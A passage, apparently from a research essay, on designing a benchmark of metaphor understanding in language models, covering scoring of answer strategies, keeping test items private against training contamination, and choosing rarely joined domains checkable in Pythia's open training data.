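| Guessing | 50 | 25 |
| Always giving the answer that is more probable without the metaphor | 50 | 0 |
| Following the association of the changed word | 0 | 0 |
| Working out the comparison | 100 | 100 |

Real models would mix these strategies, so researchers would still need to control for answers based on a single word and for items that people find unclear.

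*LatestEval* (2023) builds reading tests from texts newer than the models, then checks that these texts are about as unpredictable to the models as fresh Wikipedia articles. A metaphor test could also use newer texts, but its items would have to stay private as well, because the next model could be trained on them once they were published.

A test of whether a model can connect two domains for the first time should use metaphors that join domains writers have rarely or never joined. New wording alone isn't enough. The snowplough pair relies on the common idea that problems are obstacles on a road, so a model could succeed by extending a pattern it already knew. Researchers can't check how often two domains were joined in the training text of most commercial models, but they can for Pythia, whose training text anyone can search.
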